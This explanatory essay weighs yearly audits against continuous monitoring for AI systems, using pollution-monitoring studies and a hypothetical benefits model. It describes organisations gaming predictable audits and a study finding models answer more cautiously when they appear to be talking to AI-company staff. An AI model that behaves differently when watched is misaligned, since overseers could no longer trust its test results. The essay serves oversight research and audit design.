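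Satellites can estimate pollution on the other five days, because particles in the air scatter and absorb sunlight. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 around 1,193 sites that were monitored one day in six. Pollution was 1.6 per cent higher on unmonitored days. The gap was more than 7 per cent when the county's average for the previous month had been above the annual limit, and was not detectable when pollution was far below the limit.

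Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the gap is hard to explain without the monitoring schedule. Sites monitored daily had no such gap. When 490 monitoring sites closed, a gap of about 2 per cent at those sites disappeared, mainly because pollution rose on the days that had been monitored. Polluters had apparently been cutting back on those days without polluting more on the others.

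Even a modest gap can decide whether a county passes. Suppose pollution is 7 per cent higher on the five unmonitored days all year. Taking the monitored day as 1, the true average is

(1 + 5 × 1.07) / 6 ≈ 1.058.

A county with a true average of 15.8 micrograms per cubic metre would then record 14.9, just under the annual limit of 15 at the time.

Local governments probably played a part, since they share the penalties when a county fails. Many issue public warnings on high-pollution days, asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that a new warning was about 10 per cent more likely on a monitored day, although the increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories, which run at about 60 per cent of capacity and can easily shift work to another day. Coal power plants often run around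 the clock, so they have less room to shift work.

Continuous monitoring may not be necessary to solve the problem. At sites monitored every third day, the gap was below 0.3 per cent and could have been due to chance. However, some gaming remained at those sites that were far from any daily monitor.

Several AI checks are just as predictable. Employers in New York City know when their next bias audit is due, and the largest frontier developers will know when to expect the yearly Illinois audit. Predictability matters most when an organisation can easily change what the auditor sees for a short time. A company can switch a setting or a model version in minutes, which is easier than idling a sawmill. In 2015 the EPA found that Volkswagen's diesel cars systematically polluted less in tests than on the road. An auditor who tests an AI system on an announced day may likewise see better behaviour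 than the system shows in normal use.

An auditor who works from a full year of logs is much harder to fool in this way because the logs cover every day. That protection depends on the auditor getting the logs for every month, and Local Law 144 lets auditors leave some months out if they disclose it.

### Auditors whom the factories paid

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many heavily polluting plants must submit a yearly audit from a private firm that they choose and pay. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

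The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors' fees depended on their accuracy and ranged from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

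Under the old system, about 56 per cent of the engineers' own readings were within the legal limits, but the auditors put the figure at about 85 per cent. The new system cut this overstatement from 29 percentage points to roughly five.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one, so the improvement can't be due only to more honest firms joining the scheme.

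About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants faced the greatest risk of penalties if auditors reported honestly, because the regulator mostly reserved closures and power cuts for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three points, which could be due to chance. A few very high readings under the old system also inflate the estimated reduction in pollution, which falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the top 1 per cent of readings are capped.

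Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. But plants still knew when the auditor was coming and could have cleaned up for the visit, so even accurate readings may not have reflected their usual pollution.

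The Illinois audits will share the main weakness of the old Gujarat system, because the developer will choose and pay its auditor. The ban on tying the fee to the result stops developers from openly paying for a good report, but an auditor may still go easy on a client in the hope of being hired again. Employers also choose their auditors under Local Law 144. Federal inspectors general are in a better position because they don't rely on the security chief they audit for their next contract.

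A well-known AI auditor might have more reputation to lose than a small audit firm in Gujarat, and that could restrain it, although large, prominent US financial auditors and credit rating agencies have had serious failures. An auditor's independence also doesn't help if nobody outside the audited organisation sees the result, as when some New York employers kept their bias audits to themselves.

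### Automatic reporting in China

Before 2013, China's local environmental bureaus collected air pollution data and sent them to the central government, which did not check them. Local officials' promotions depended partly on meeting targets, and they could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number. A new system then sent readings from each station to the central government in real time and raised an alert if neighbouring stations disagreed. It used the existing instruments for PM10, particles up to 10 micrometres across.

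*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2020) compared readings just before and after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported PM10 immediately rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre, or 35 per cent of the average after the change. Satellite readings did not jump, so the air had not suddenly become dirtier.

The rise was even larger, at 57 micrograms, in the 84 cities that waited for the deadline. This comparison matters because cities could switch early, and some might have chosen a season that would hide past manipulation. Of 74 cities with enough data for a separate estimate, 33 had a statistically significant rise. Poorer cities and those with dirtier air understated their pollution more. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main results and found that they held under other ways of handling the weather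 data.

The reform removed local officials' chance to edit instrument readings before they reached the central government. Most AI monitoring still leaves room for such editing. Under Article 72 of the EU's AI Act, for example, a provider decides what to tell the authorities even if its software logs everything automatically. The closest US federal counterpart to the Chinese system is CDM, through which agencies share detailed device records with CISA.

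Automatic stations can also stop recording when pollution is likely to be high. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether US monitors tended to shut down when local governments issued pollution alerts based on their own forecasts. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found suspicious clusters in 14 metropolitan areas. Most monitors passed the test, but readings from the most polluted days matter most for compliance.

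Missing data can mislead even if nobody intends it. For example, Anthropic's contractor platforms ran without the bioweapon filters and without a record of what those filters would have flagged.

### Sensors without penalties

Gujarat's regulator later required factories in the city of Surat, most of them textile plants, to install sensors that continuously measure particles in their chimneys. Researchers randomly chose which plants had to connect first. Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2020) report in *Continuous Emissions Monitoring Systems (CEMS) in India* that 97 per cent of the early plants were sending data in June 2019, and none of the late ones were. These figures cover 117 early and 126 late plants, fewer than the researchers had assigned to each group.

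*Monitoring Industrial Pollution in India* (Sudarshan, 2023) reports that average pollution in manual samples fell from 338 to 185 milligrams per cubic metre during the project. Pollution fell in both groups, so a before-and-after comparison would have wrongly credited the sensors with the whole 45 per cent cut. At the end, the early group's average was 19 milligrams lower than the other group's, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 75 lower to 37 higher. The trial therefore found no clear benefit, but it was too imprecise to rule out a substantial one.

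Part of the reason may be that 40 per cent of the late plants had already installed sensors, though the sensors weren't yet sending data. Their managers may have started to reduce pollution because they expected the regulator to see it soon.

The weak penalties probably mattered more. Each week the regulator texted the five worst polluters. A plant that stayed among the worst five got a letter after two weeks, a meeting after three and an inspection after four. It faced legal action only if it then failed a manual test. About a third of plants still exceeded the limit at the end of the trial, so most violators could expect no message in a given week. According to the Indian research institute CEEW, periodic manual measurement was still the only legally approved method in 2024.

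The sensors also had a weakness that the auditors in Gujarat would have recognised. A sensor produces an electrical signal *x*, and technicians use manual samples to find the numbers *a* and *b* that convert it into a concentration:

concentration = *a* + *b* × *x*.

If the calibration constant *a* is zero and someone reports half the true value of *b*, a plant that emits 280 milligrams per cubic metre will appear to emit 140, below the limit of 150, every minute of the year. Automatic recording moved the conflict of interest from the yearly audit to the calibration. In 2017 the regulator found that sensors consistently read too low when plants arranged their own calibration, and independent calibration showed much higher emissions.

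Continuous data revealed things that manual tests missed. One plant's emissions dropped while inspectors took a sample and were much higher the rest of the time. The data also became more complete once the regulator began to use them. At 66 plants, sensors transmitted more of the time after the weekly warnings began, and more again when the regulator launched a market in emissions. Sudarshan concludes that a regulator may have to commit to using the data before the technology works perfectly, because plants have little reason to maintain the technology until the regulator makes that commitment.

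*Can Pollution Markets Work in Developing Countries?* (Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2024) describes another randomised trial, which tested a market where plants needed permits for their emissions, so each recorded kilogram of pollution had a price. All the plants had sensors, but only some took part in the market. Those plants emitted 20 to 30 per cent less than the others, according to Down To Earth's *Can pollution markets work?*. The sensors made the market possible, but they can't explain the difference because both groups had them.

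Real-time data can also reduce pollution without a market if officials act on them. *Informed Enforcement*, a study of China's air monitors, found that the monitors led to more and better-targeted enforcement against local firms, and that total pollution fell. Federal cloud security has looked more like the first Surat trial, because CISA could not enforce its order on secure settings.

### When a measure becomes a target

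Under the old system in Gujarat, 73 per cent of the auditors' readings for airborne particles were between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit, compared with 19 per cent of the engineers' readings at the same plants. Auditors who filed false reports seem to have chosen numbers low enough to pass but not so low that they looked odd.

Officials in China mainly falsified PM10 readings. The central government judged cities by a pollution index that reports only the worst pollutant, which was PM10 more than 90 per cent of the time. When the monitoring stations became automatic, reported nitrogen dioxide levels rose by only 6 per cent, and sulphur dioxide showed no clear change. Greenstone and colleagues take this as a sign that officials' incentives shaped the manipulation.

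A reasonable measure of errors can also become unreliable without any false numbers, once managers have a reason to lower it. Suppose the benefits agency starts to judge its managers by how many refusals applicants overturn on appeal. Each month the agency wrongly refuses 100 people, and ten of them appeal and win. The managers can reduce that ten to five by halving the number of wrong refusals, or by moving the appeal form to a page that half as many applicants find. The second method takes almost no effort and leaves 100 people wrongly refused each month.

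Organisations can game both yearly scores and live dashboards. A yearly score encourages a burst of effort before the audit, but gives the organisation only one chance a year to learn what the auditor rewards. A dashboard makes last-minute effort less useful, but shows managers every day which actions improve the number, including those that don't reduce the risk. At the State Department, an embassy's iPost score could improve when headquarters took over the points for a flaw that nobody had fixed. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, conclude that a continuously monitored organisation may still be able to shape its reports to escape scrutiny.

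One way to detect the problem is to keep a second measure that nobody has a reason to distort. In Gujarat, the engineers also re-measured pollution at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors beforehand or passing the results to the regulator. Even these checks may have influenced the auditors, as there is tentative evidence that they reported more accurately at those plants after an engineer had checked one of their other clients.

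### What AI lacks

Pollution has an agreed unit, so if two engineers sample the same chimney a few days apart and one regularly finds far less, somebody can investigate. Two AI auditors can disagree in good faith because they chose different groups, months or definitions of a harmful answer, so paying them to agree with a re-check would reward them for guessing the other auditor's choices.

The method could still work for AI failures that auditors can count. A second auditor could recalculate a hiring tool's selection rates from the same records, or check a sample of benefit refusals against applicants' payslips. The method would not work for a developer's claim that the risk of catastrophe is "low", because nobody can re-measure that risk.

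Many AI systems also lack an outside measure like the satellites, which observed US counties and Chinese cities without needing permission. Public chatbots are a partial exception, because a researcher can send one the same questions from an ordinary account on random days and compare the answers with what the company reports. But the researcher would not see what the chatbot tells other people.

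Nobody outside the benefits agency could do even that without submitting false applications. When a company uses AI only internally, outsiders may not learn of a failure until it affects them. Hugging Face detected OpenAI's agents with its own security data, but the agents were already inside its systems by then.

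## How can the two be combined, and what does that cost?

An organisation can continuously monitor whatever changes fast, audit its governance once a year, and review a system before the next audit is due if the model changes or something goes wrong. Recent proposals mostly follow this outline but differ in how much of the yearly audit they keep. The main costs are for engineers to build the monitoring, analysts to act on its findings, and auditors who can tell whether it works.

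### Three positions

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, treat internal auditors' usual review schedule as the professional baseline and automated auditing as a complement to it. Internal auditors work for a company but report to its board, which gives them some independence from its managers. They typically review high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every 12 to 24 months and low-risk areas every 24 to 36 months.

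ETSI, a European standards organisation, proposes replacing most periodic evaluation with evidence collected continuously. Under its *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), an organisation lists the rules that apply to a system and turns each into a metric with a threshold. Software then collects data from the system, compares them with the thresholds and updates the system's conformity status. The next round of measurements shows whether a repair worked. In a traditional audit, people assess conformity through interviews, document reviews and judgement, then issue one report. ETSI (2026) called such audits "no longer sufficient" for AI when it launched the method, though it acknowledges in the specification that the EU's AI Act doesn't require this approach.

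Brundage and colleagues assign each method to the risks it suits. This seems the most sensible of the three positions, because ETSI's approach works only for requirements that someone can express as a number. Software can check the refusal rate among self-employed applicants every week once a person has thought to measure it, but no obvious metric shows whether an engineer would dare to delay a launch.

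In practice, Gomez and colleagues are close to this position, since they also recommend yearly audits mainly for governance and stable controls. The larger disagreement is over who should audit. Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit alone too dependent on the company to give outsiders credible assurance. Gomez and colleagues recognise this problem and favour an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists.

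### Conclusions that expire

Brundage and colleagues suggest holding deep reviews of governance, safety culture, incident response and security once or twice a year. Training runs, new releases and serious incidents would each trigger an extra review. Faster change, greater risk or a demand for more certainty can all justify more frequent checks.

A proposed scheme called "live certification" would let audit conclusions lapse. The conditions on a certificate might include the model version, the safety settings and how the company makes the model available. After a material change, the auditor would flag or downgrade the certificate until somebody had reviewed the system. Similarly, an aviation organisation that no longer meets the terms of its approval must apply to amend it.

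It is hard to decide which changes are material, and Brundage and colleagues say there is no consensus on this for AI. If every change counts, a system that engineers update weekly needs 52 reviews a year, but the benefits agency's new web form would not have triggered a review if only a new model counts. A workable compromise is to run a short automated test after every change and call in a reviewer only if the results shift.

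*R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems, gives evidence a validity period. Somebody reviews the evidence when that period ends or when a listed condition changes, whichever comes first, so a review still happens if nobody reports a change. An expiry date also requires an official to decide whether to continue, which ongoing authorisation at federal agencies does not always require. The periods suggested in *R-BED* are illustrative defaults, and each organisation would have to justify its own.

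### When the provider changes the model

Many organisations use a model through a provider's API and cannot control when it changes. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) measured how quickly a fairness audit goes out of date in this situation. Language models from five providers read a start-up's pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026.

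Providers had retired two of the four first-round models within a year and withdrawn a third from the service that Facchini used. The fourth, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same name, but its pattern of bias had changed. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and its preference for French names over White American ones from 0.30 to zero. No single change was statistically significant on the strictest test, but the change in the overall pattern was (p = 0.005).

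A fund with a year-old audit would still have been right that its model favoured elite universities, because the bias appeared in all 16 test runs, but it could have been wrong about how the model favoured them. DeepSeek's older model mainly gave elite founders larger sums, while its successor mainly funded them more often, and the gap in funding rates grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. These results come from one invented task. Facchini couldn't tell whether OpenAI had replaced GPT-4.1 or only changed how it ran the model, but the fund's audit is out of date either way.

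Providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, and in both cases that Facchini could check, they gave less than promised. Facchini wants providers to announce changes and to identify the exact model version in every response, so that deployers know when to repeat an audit. Until providers do this, a deployer can send the model the same test cases every week and repeat the audit if the answers shift markedly.

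### Fresh evidence and the burden of collecting it

Gomez and colleagues compare how fast different kinds of audit evidence go out of date. Test results for a model go out of date fastest, because new versions appear and users find new ways around its safeguards. Evidence about logging and access controls lasts longer, and evidence about who makes decisions lasts longest. Governance audits, which gather this last kind of evidence, are also the cheapest because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, but they can miss technical failures. For example, the credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident procedures before its 2017 breach, yet it left known vulnerabilities unpatched.

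Quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries because each one often takes several weeks of interviews, document requests and follow-up. If each takes six weeks, a team audited every quarter spends 24 weeks a year under review. Gomez and colleagues would therefore reserve quarterly audits for the risks that change fastest and for the period after a serious incident.

For an unexpected problem, they recommend a rapid review of six to eight weeks, which gives more limited assurance than a full audit. Even this is slow for a leading AI developer. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days. A review that began on the day of a release would finish about two months before the next one. Reviewing every release this way would take about 20 to 27 weeks a year.

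Automated auditing spares staff from repeated requests for the same logs, and it can reveal a fault almost at once. But a company has to build the data feeds, keep them working and store large amounts of sensitive data securely. Internal audit teams often lack the digital skills for this.

### How long a fault waits

The value of more frequent reviews depends on how good each one is. Suppose a fault can arise at any time, reviews come every *T* months, and each review catches an existing fault with probability *p*. The next review is on average half an interval away. An average of (1 − *p*)/*p* reviews then miss the fault before one catches it, and each miss adds *T* months. The average delay is therefore

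*T*/2 + *T*(1 − *p*)/*p*.

With yearly reviews that catch half of all faults, this gives 6 + 12 = 18 months. Quarterly reviews of the same quality give 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 months.

| Time between reviews | Delay if *p* = 0.1 | Delay if *p* = 0.5 | Delay if *p* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 114 months | 18 months | 7.3 months |
| 3 months | 28.5 months | 4.5 months | 1.8 months |
| 1 month | 9.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.6 months |

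The gain disappears if auditors spread the same effort over more reviews. If a team replaces one yearly audit with four shallow ones and *p* falls from 0.5 to 0.125, the average delay rises from 18 months to 22.5.

If *p* is zero, checking more often does not help. The benefits agency's files contained nothing about the wrong refusals, so an auditor who read them every day would not have found the refusals either.

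The formula also assumes that a fault is no harder to find after one review has missed it. Suppose half of all faults leave traces in an organisation's documents, and a document review finds all of those. Four independent reviews that each found half the faults would together find 1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94 per cent, but four document reviews would find the same half each time. An organisation that runs four checks should therefore vary them, for example by following a document review with a batch of invented applications.

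Continuous monitoring can detect a fault quickly even if each reading is weak, provided that the errors are independent. Suppose the benefits agency had tracked only its overall refusal rate, with an alert at three standard deviations above normal. The faulty form would have had about a 29 per cent chance of triggering the alert in any one week. Because chance variation in one week is independent of the next, the average delay before an alert would have been about three weeks.

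### Seventeen random reviews

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, work out how many cases an auditor needs to examine. AI now writes most of the code at leading AI companies, and they worry that nobody there will understand it. They propose that independent auditors pick pieces of research work and question the people responsible, who must answer without AI help. If a share *f* of all the work would fail and the auditors examine *n* pieces at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is

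1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a quarter of the work would fail review, auditors who review 17 pieces have about a 99 per cent chance (1 − 0.75¹⁷) of finding at least one failure. For the same chance, they need 90 reviews if 5 per cent of the work would fail, and 459 if 1 per cent would. The calculation assumes that the auditors choose at random, that failures are independent, and that the auditors recognise every failure they examine. If they recognise only half, they need 35 reviews instead of 17.

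The same method would suit the benefits agency. After the form changed, 20 of the 108 refusals each week were wrong. A caseworker who compared 23 randomly chosen refusals with the applicants' payslips would have had about a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one wrong refusal. The checks would have taken about a working day, at 20 minutes each.

Interviewed by Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt objects that random samples reveal only what has already happened. Somebody still has to test the system with unusual inputs to anticipate new kinds of failure.

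### A schedule for the benefits model

A combined scheme for the benefits model might look like this.

| Check | When | What it covers | Who does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Hourly to weekly | Refusal rates by type of applicant, stated incomes, missing data, model version | Software, with an analyst on duty |
| Early review | After a change to the model, form or benefit rules, a serious complaint, or a confirmed alert | Invented applications and a random sample of recent refusals | The model team and one outsider |
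| Yearly audit | At least every 12 months | Change control, responsibilities, caseworkers' freedom to overrule the model, the monitoring itself | Independent auditor |

The new web form would have triggered an early review before it launched if the web team had known it had to tell the model team. The invented applications have to go through the form itself, because an engineer who fed correct monthly incomes straight into the model would have seen no error.

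The agency also has to decide in advance who can stop the model. At OpenAI, staff traced the June 2026 alert to its cause but let the test continue. Bodkin and colleagues would make the pause automatic. If the people responsible couldn't explain a piece of work, the company would have to hold back every release that depends on it, even during an appeal. Nobody has tried this at a leading AI company. Under a milder rule, the benefits agency could let the duty manager suspend the model as soon as a check of the files confirms an error, and require a director's signature to restart it.

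Suspending the model creates more work for caseworkers. Suppose a caseworker needs ten minutes per application with the model and 45 without it. Suspending it for all 400 weekly applications would add 233 hours of work a week, or about six full-time staff. Suspending it only for the 40 self-employed applicants would add 23 hours. A manager with no spare caseworkers will be reluctant to suspend the model for everyone, so a switch that can suspend it for a single group is worth building.

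### Testing the monitoring

Gomez and colleagues want auditors to test whether logs capture the relevant events, whether alerts are useful to the people who receive them, and whether staff can contain a problem under real conditions. The most direct test is to plant a fault. For example, an auditor could submit a batch of invented applications with misread incomes, then time how long staff take to read the alert, open the files and suspend the model. *R-BED* lists such scheduled challenges as a separate activity from monitoring and calendar reviews.

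Other tests need only records. An auditor can recalculate one dashboard figure from the raw data, which would expose errors such as double-counted laptops. She can also check a list of every place a model runs against a list of the places staff monitor. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives monitoring coverage as an example of what evaluators need to examine. Such a comparison could have revealed the contractor platforms where Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off.

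If an auditor plants ten faults and the monitoring catches all ten, its true detection rate could still be as low as 74 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. These tests also include only faults that somebody has thought of, so they don't measure how well the monitoring detects unforeseen ones.

Automated audit tools need checking, as do any tools that check them, which Gomez and colleagues warn could become an "infinite regress". An organisation can end the chain by having a person compare a few of the system's decisions with the original documents.

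### Evaluators inside the company

Some AI companies have started giving outside reviewers standing access, which could combine an auditor's independence with an employee's view of daily events. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began receiving employee-like access in October and will publish its risk assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised.

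Apollo Research argues that tests just before a model's release could not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The point about timing is fair, although Apollo is seeking this kind of work itself.

Daily contact can also weaken an evaluator's independence. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law, told Krywko that placing auditors among a company's staff was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". In its open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the AI Evaluator Forum asks for several evaluating organisations at each company, full editorial control for the evaluators, and no payment that depends on their findings. Bodkin and colleagues also propose rotating the auditors. These safeguards should help, but the company would still control access, and the Gujarat experiment showed how readily auditors can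 favour whoever hires them.

Even an independent evaluator may not see a model's normal behaviour. Steinhardt's organisation, Transluce, gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be talking to them. Models tended to answer more cautiously when that person seemed to work for an AI company. The effect was small on average, but it is a reason to compare test results with data from ordinary use.

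### Staff, skills and data

Qualified auditors are scarce. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Bodkin and colleagues note that few organisations can do this work and that those organisations have only a handful of leading developers as potential clients. Their own method needs auditors with specialist technical knowledge, so they expect it to be hard to extend beyond the largest AI companies.

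Regulators and deployers both need analysts if they combine audits with continuous monitoring. A regulator that receives live data but can't analyse them may check only that the data arrived. One vendor made this complaint about the first monthly reports from federal agencies. For deployers, even a fairly accurate monitor of rare events can produce more false alarms than a small team can read.

Staff cuts make this harder. Rudolf Rojas, the Agriculture Department official who called keeping a person involved "untenable" in October 2026, hopes that AI agents can do the work and report back. But Will reports that Rojas would let them run alone only where an agency has a very good risk management framework, has analysed its networks and isolated them well. Meeting those conditions also takes skilled staff. Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection, who wants to keep people involved, compared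 leaving them out to giving a child a gun and said that whoever does so remains responsible.

Monitoring can also conflict with data protection, because more detailed logs reveal more about individuals. *AI Trust OS* (2026), a proposed system for overseeing a company's AI, is designed so that it cannot collect source code, personal data or the history of users' prompts. This addresses much of the privacy concern but limits what the system can find. To catch the income error, the benefits agency needs to know each applicant's type of employment. It could keep only weekly totals, such as 32 refusals among 40 self-employed applicants, and open individual files after an alert. However, even a total can identify someone in a very small group.

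*AI Trust OS* also claims that telemetry "eliminates the category of unknown AI systems". This claim is too strong, because employees can still use AI through personal accounts.

### Small deployers

A small council that uses a similar benefits model could find the fault from its refusal counts even with few applicants, but it would take about a month instead of a week. Suppose it receives four self-employed applications a week, a tenth of the agency's number. One week of data would rarely be convincing. Over four weeks, the council would expect about five refusals, with a standard deviation of 1.8, but the faulty form would produce about 13. By then, about eight people would have received a wrong answer.

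A council that can't afford engineers can have a clerk do that count in a spreadsheet for a single model. For anything more elaborate, ETSI says an organisation has to set up its method separately for each system but can often reuse the work for similar ones. A vendor could therefore build the monitoring once and supply it to every customer. The council would then depend on the vendor to report its own faults, so the council should still check a few refusals itself.

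The council can't control when the provider changes the model either. It could run an open-weight model on its own computers and choose when to update it, but it would have to pay for the computers and the people to run them. A cheaper option is a contract that requires the provider to give notice of every change and keep the old version available for a few weeks.

A yearly independent audit is harder for a small organisation to afford. Ten councils using the same model could share an auditor and split the cost, since much of the work would be identical. The auditor would have to keep each council's figures separate, because combined figures could hide a faulty form at one council, much as pooled hiring data can hide one employer's low ratio.
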